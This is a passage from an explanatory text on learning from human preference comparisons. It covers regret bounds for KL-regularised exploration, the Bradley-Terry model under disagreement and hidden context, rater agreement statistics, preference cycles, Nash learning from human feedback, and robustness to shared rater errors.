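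The measured gain is more secure, but only for simulated choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The experiment also uses the same simulator for training and evaluation, so it cannot detect overoptimisation of that simulator. A test with human judges would need only about 20,000 comparisons for the directed algorithm, fewer than many existing datasets contain.

### Does the learner need to explore deliberately?

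In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner that always acts on its current estimates can get stuck on a poor action, and even the best algorithm's worst-case regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T. With a KL penalty, regret can grow as slowly as log T. Between 20,000 and 200,000 rounds, √T more than triples, while log T rises by less than a quarter. Zhao and colleagues first proved such a bound for an optimistic algorithm, and Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a learner can achieve one without optimism.

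Their algorithm uses *greedy sampling*. In each round, the current policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other. The learner then fits the reward to all the choices so far, and the next policy is the penalised optimum for that fitted reward. The method is called greedy because the learner uses its estimate without adding a bonus for uncertainty. The policy is still random, as every penalised optimum is.

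Two properties of the penalty make this work. The first is that small errors in the estimated reward cause very small shortfalls. The derivation of the closed-form optimum showed that a policy's shortfall is β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, and this divergence grows with the square of the error in the reward. In the running example with β = 1, overestimating C's reward by 0.2 causes a shortfall of 0.005, and overestimating it by 0.4 causes a shortfall of 0.019, about four times as much. Squared errors typically shrink like 1/t after t comparisons, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. In an ordinary bandit, the shortfall can be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks like 1/√t, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T.

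Second, the learner keeps getting data on every answer that matters. C has a 20% chance of being the reference policy's answer in every round, however low its estimated reward falls. The learned policy also stays within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an estimate that is accurate on the reference policy's answers cannot be extremely inaccurate on the learned policy's answers.

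The bound of Wu and colleagues is proportional to

$$e^{1/\beta}\;d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and d is the *eluder dimension*, which measures how often a new pair can still reveal a difference between candidates that earlier pairs did not. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the learner finds the best fit and the exact optimum in every round. (A second version drops the Bradley-Terry model and seeks a policy that no other policy beats on the penalised objective.)

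At β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000, so the theorem guarantees that regret grows slowly but still allows it to be very large. The optimistic bound does not have this factor. In a simulation with six actions, five features and β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than optimism, and their regret curves had a similar shape.

This helps reconcile the theorem with the experiments. Growth rates ignore constant factors, so two algorithms can both have regret proportional to log T even if one needs ten times as many comparisons, which matters a great deal to someone paying for labels. The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments. SEA and the DeepMind algorithms draw both answers from the current policy, and DeepMind's penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent weights, so no fixed reference policy keeps neglected answers in the data.

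Some of the evidence agrees with the theory. In experiments by Liu, Asghari and their colleagues, random pairs of fresh answers improved on offline data without deliberate exploration. The analysis by Kim and colleagues also needs no uncertainty bonus. For most developers, collecting fresh answers is therefore the first improvement to make. Directed selection adds further savings when judgments are expensive and developers have the resources to generate many candidates and maintain an ensemble.

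The assumption that the true reward is among the candidates is harder to satisfy. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study a learner whose best available reward function is still wrong by up to ζ on some answer. They prove a regret bound proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}+T\zeta^2\right)$$

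The first term grows slowly, but the second grows with every round. If ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the second term allows an average shortfall of about 0.1 per round, no matter how many rounds the learner completes. Their algorithm is optimistic and observes rewards directly, so neither a lack of exploration nor the use of comparisons causes the extra term. ζ is the largest error on any answer, so a reward model that is accurate almost everywhere can still have a large ζ if it badly misjudges one unusual kind of answer.

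## When people disagree or the model of their choices is wrong

The uncertainty estimates described so far measure how far a fitted reward might be from the one that unlimited comparisons would give. But even that reward can be wrong, because people may want different things, choose by a rule other than Bradley-Terry, or make the same mistake. With enough data, every member of an ensemble can then converge to the same reward, even if it describes nobody's preferences.

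### A reward that represents nobody

Suppose 70% of the people who ask why the sky is blue are reading the answer. They value C, which explains sunsets, 1 unit above the brief answer B. The other 30% are listening to a voice assistant while busy with something else, and value C 5 units below B. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own values, C wins this share of comparisons:

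$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-5)=0.512+0.002=0.514$$

The fitted reward of C is therefore 0.055 above that of B. With a million votes the standard error is 0.002, so an ensemble would show almost no uncertainty about this difference. But the value of C is on average 0.8 below that of B (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8). With β = 0.1, training on the fitted reward multiplies the odds of C against B by 1.7, while training on the mean value would divide them by about 3,000.

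The mean makes sense only if a unit of value is worth the same to readers and listeners, and votes cannot show whether it is. A Bradley-Terry unit measures how consistently someone chooses. A gap of 5 units means that a listener picks B 99.3% of the time, but the preference behind those choices could be strong, or mild and easy to apply. If a listener's unit mattered a fifth as much as a reader's, the same votes would give a mean of +0.4. Many economists reject such comparisons between people for this reason. Anyone who agrees with them can still object that pooling hides a conflict, but cannot claim that −0.8 is the right answer.

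### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or mood, or the instructions they received. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave out the grants, which helps most users slightly but harms a minority badly.

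They prove that, with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes, uniformly random pairs and a reward function that can take any values. The reason is that at the best fit, ignoring any penalty, the loss has zero slope in each answer's reward, so

$$\sum_b P(a\succ b)=\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)$$

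The left side adds up how often answer a really wins, and the right side adds up how often the fitted model predicts it will win. The right side is larger for answers with higher fitted rewards, so ranking answers by fitted reward gives the same order as ranking them by how often they really win.

Borda count can overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, so its average vote share is 60%. Red loses to blue but beats green unanimously, so it averages 70% and wins. Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If two of blue's three supporters pretend to like red least, red's average falls to 50% and blue wins.

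*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more reassuring result, that RLHF follows the majority when a single person judges each pair. But the "majority" on each pair is then that one person's choice, which may not match what most people would choose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean value from comparisons alone. Their *distributional preference learning* instead estimates how much the value of an answer varies with the hidden context. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that a beats b with probability

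$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread s represents disagreement, so it need not shrink as data accumulate, unlike epistemic uncertainty.

They tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward models were not given the criterion. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict. The researchers then scored answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A second version of their method, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its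 distribution, did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. This rule judges an answer mainly by the criterion it does worst on. That works well for harmful requests, but in other settings it could give a few people with extreme views a veto.

Anonymous votes may not contain enough information for such a method. C would also win 51.4% of comparisons if everyone valued it 0.055 above B. Two different people agree 50% of the time in both cases, so developers need several judgments from the same person to distinguish the cases. If everyone is nearly indifferent, people who judge the pair twice, independently, give the same verdict 50% of the time. With the readers and listeners, they do so 72% of the time.

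### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues' figure of 72.6% agreement is typical. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed 57.8% of the time. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts.

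In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagree. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters preferred different ones, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They read samples of these pairs and attributed over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

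This is good evidence that raters had something reasonable to disagree about, but it does not show that each rater would choose the same way again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer in only 68.0%. For preferences they had first described as slight, the figure was 58.6%. The sample is small, with a sampling error of about 5 points, and the task was unusual (judging how an assistant uses its memory of the user). But if people agree with themselves about as often as they agree with others, stable differences in taste cannot explain most of the disagreement. Researchers need repeated judgments on ordinary preference data to find out whether they do.

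Reward models are poor at detecting disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues tested a public reward model, Skywork, on MultiPref. On pairs where raters agreed on the better answer, the model gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the figure was still 76%. When they trained reward models to output distributions, using every rater's label instead of the majority's, the chance of ranking a pair that raters disagreed on as more divisive than one they agreed on rose by 16 percentage points.

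### Choices that no single reward explains

The Bradley-Terry formula can be wrong even when people agree. For instance, assuming that 10% of choices are random raises the reward gap for a nine-to-one vote from 2.2 to 2.8, and we cannot determine which gap is right by collecting more votes on that pair. With β = 1, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of B against A by 9, and a gap of 2.8 multiplies them by 17. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that when the rule linking rewards to choices is unknown, it can be impossible to determine the best policy, even with only two candidate rules.

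The formula also ignores how similar two answers are. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predicted, apparently because people judge near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the error affects the size of reward gaps more than their direction.

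Cycles are a more serious problem because they leave no correct order to find. Suppose three groups rank the answers about the sky as follows:

- 40% want detail and prefer C to B to A.
- 35% want brevity and prefer B to A to C.
- 25% want a friendly tone and prefer A to C to B.

Each person's preferences are consistent, yet 65% of people prefer C to B, 75% prefer B to A and 60% prefer A to C. The best Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0.33 and 0.27. It ranks B first, although most people prefer C to B. It also predicts that C beats A 57% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. If people compared only B with C, the fit would rank C above B. A fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs people compare, even with unlimited votes.

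Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no cycles, some reward can reproduce every majority preference. They also show that with three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 very quickly as the number of answers grows. Their model assumes that no ranking of the answers is vastly more likely than another, but real raters nearly all put gibberish last. A cycle among poor answers would also do little harm as long as one answer beats all the others. Under the same assumption, the chance that such an answer exists falls slowly as the number of answers grows. With three raters, a hundred times as many answers makes it roughly ten times less likely.

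There is little direct evidence about cycles in people's judgments of chatbot answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of the triples it tested, depending on the judge, but the judges were language models. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples. With the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 from the running example and one vote per pair, choices that follow Bradley-Terry exactly still form a cycle 12.7% of the time. Rates like those in the paper therefore do not show that Bradley-Terry is wrong.

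Developers who clean their data must decide what caused a cycle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes correcting or down-weighting labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This removes mistakes if the cycle came from careless voting, but discards some people's real preferences if it came from groups like the three above.

### The von Neumann winner and Nash learning

If no answer beats all the others, a random choice among them can still avoid losing on average. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) shows that there is always a von Neumann winner, the policy mentioned earlier that wins at least half the time against any other. If two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison, the game treats them identically. Neither can have an advantage when both play as well as possible, so the best policy guarantees at least a 50% chance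 of winning.

For a cycle of three answers, the weight of each is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins are 30 points for C over B, 20 for A over C and 50 for B over A. The von Neumann winner therefore gives A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. Against an opponent that always gives A, it wins

$$0.3\times0.5+0.2\times0.75+0.5\times0.4=0.5$$

and the same calculation against B or C also gives exactly 0.5.

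Dudík and colleagues point out another advantage of the von Neumann winner, which matters for language because many answers are paraphrases of one another. Suppose people also compare a reworded copy of B. B's average win rate falls from 55% to 53% because it ties with its copy, while C's rises from 52.5% to 57%. The Borda ranking now puts C first, although nobody's opinion has changed. The von Neumann winner just divides B's 20% between B and its copy.

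*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applies this idea to language models. It replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, a network that takes two answers and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. The two players are both language models with a KL penalty. As in IPO, an answer's chance of beating a fixed opponent acts as the reward, so the closed-form optimum applies. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy, both use the same policy:

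$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi\mid x)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The policy now appears on both sides of the equation, so training has to approach the solution in steps. In one of Munos and colleagues' algorithms, the current policy writes one answer, and a blend of the current and initial policies writes the other. The predicted preference is the reward in a policy gradient update. In the example with β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 27% of the time, B 41% and C 32%. As β shrinks, the equilibrium approaches the von Neumann winner. Wu and colleagues' greedy sampling theorem also covers this objective, for which the previous regret bound grew with √T.

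Giving up the reward has several drawbacks. A reward model for 1,000 answers has to learn 999 differences, while a preference model has to learn 499,500 probabilities. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C no longer determine how A compares with C. Best-of-n sampling needs a tournament because single answers have no score. The user also gets an answer chosen by lottery. In the example, the lottery gives the vague answer A 30% of the time, although 75% of people prefer B to A.

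Nash learning also doesn't solve the problem of the readers and listeners. When B and C are the only options, C wins 51.4% of comparisons, so the von Neumann winner always gives C. A preference model predicts how many people prefer an answer but doesn't measure how much it matters to them.

### When raters share a mistake

If answer D, the wrong explanation of sunsets, is long and confident, raters who cannot check it might judge it as if its reward were 2, when its true reward is 0. D would then beat B, whose true reward is 1, 73.1% of the time. Ten thousand votes would put D's lead at 1, with a standard error of only 0.02. Assuming that 10% of choices are random does not help, because random errors favour neither answer, while these favour D.

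Recent methods instead minimise the loss under the worst choice probabilities consistent with the data. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) assumes that each recorded probability may be wrong by up to ρ. If the margin m is the difference between two answers' implicit rewards, moving the probability by ρ changes the expected DPO loss by ρ|m|, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m. The worst-case loss is therefore the usual loss plus the average of ρ|m|, which penalises large margins.

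For a single pair, the penalty has the same effect as lowering a winning share of p to p − ρ, or to one half if p is within ρ of it. With ρ = 0.1, D's 73.1% becomes 63.1% and its lead over B falls from 1 to 0.54. Cancelling the lead would need ρ = 0.231, but this would also cancel people's genuine preference for B over A, which is just as strong. The method limits the damage from errors whose direction is unknown, but it reduces biases and genuine preferences of equal strength by the same amount.

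*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to the Nash game. The opponent chooses both a competing policy and preference probabilities within a fixed KL divergence of the estimates. This targets what the researchers call fragile consensus, where a policy relies on majorities too slim to trust. Turning C's 51.4% into an even split takes a divergence of only 0.0004, compared with 0.02 for a 60% majority, so their policy would hedge between B and C. But it would hedge because the vote was close, however bad C was for the listeners. In their summarisation tests, language model judges preferred the robust policy's summaries to those from ordinary Nash learning in five of six set-ups. The researchers say the experiments illustrate the method but do not verify its guarantees.

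When raters share a mistake, developers need a different kind of evidence. They could give raters more time or sources to check, or choose raters with relevant expertise. They could also test the reward model on pairs where a long, confident answer is known to be false.

### Whose preferences count

More votes of the same kind reduce sampling error but solve none of the problems in this section. Repeated judgments from identifiable people can reveal stable disagreement, and distributional models can flag the answers it affects. Nash learning deals with cycles. None of these determines what the model should answer when people want different things. For the readers and listeners, reasonable rules give different results:

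| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest mean value, with equal units | B |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry reward | C, by 0.055 |
| Von Neumann winner | Always C |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Depends on each group's zero point |
| Separate answers for each group | C for readers, B for listeners |

MaxMin-RLHF, one of the alternatives mentioned in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), aims for the fourth rule. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's scores, so developers have to choose the baseline against which a group counts as worse off. If both groups score B at 0, giving C can only hurt the listeners, so the rule always gives B. If both score C at 0, giving B can only hurt the readers, so it always gives C. If both score the starting policy's average at 0, any change hurts one group, so the rule leaves the policy unchanged.

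Personalisation avoids the conflict when an answer affects only the person who asked, but it requires enough data to learn what each person wants. It does not settle whether a model should refuse a request that could harm someone else, and refusals were a common source of disagreement in MultiPref.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to RLHF. With at least three options, no method of combining everyone's rankings into one can always respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair using only people's views of that pair, and avoid letting one person dictate the result. Whoever chooses the method must therefore decide which condition to give up. The choice of raters also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises an implicit rule for combining their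 views, not society's preferences. That rule gives more weight to people who label more pairs.
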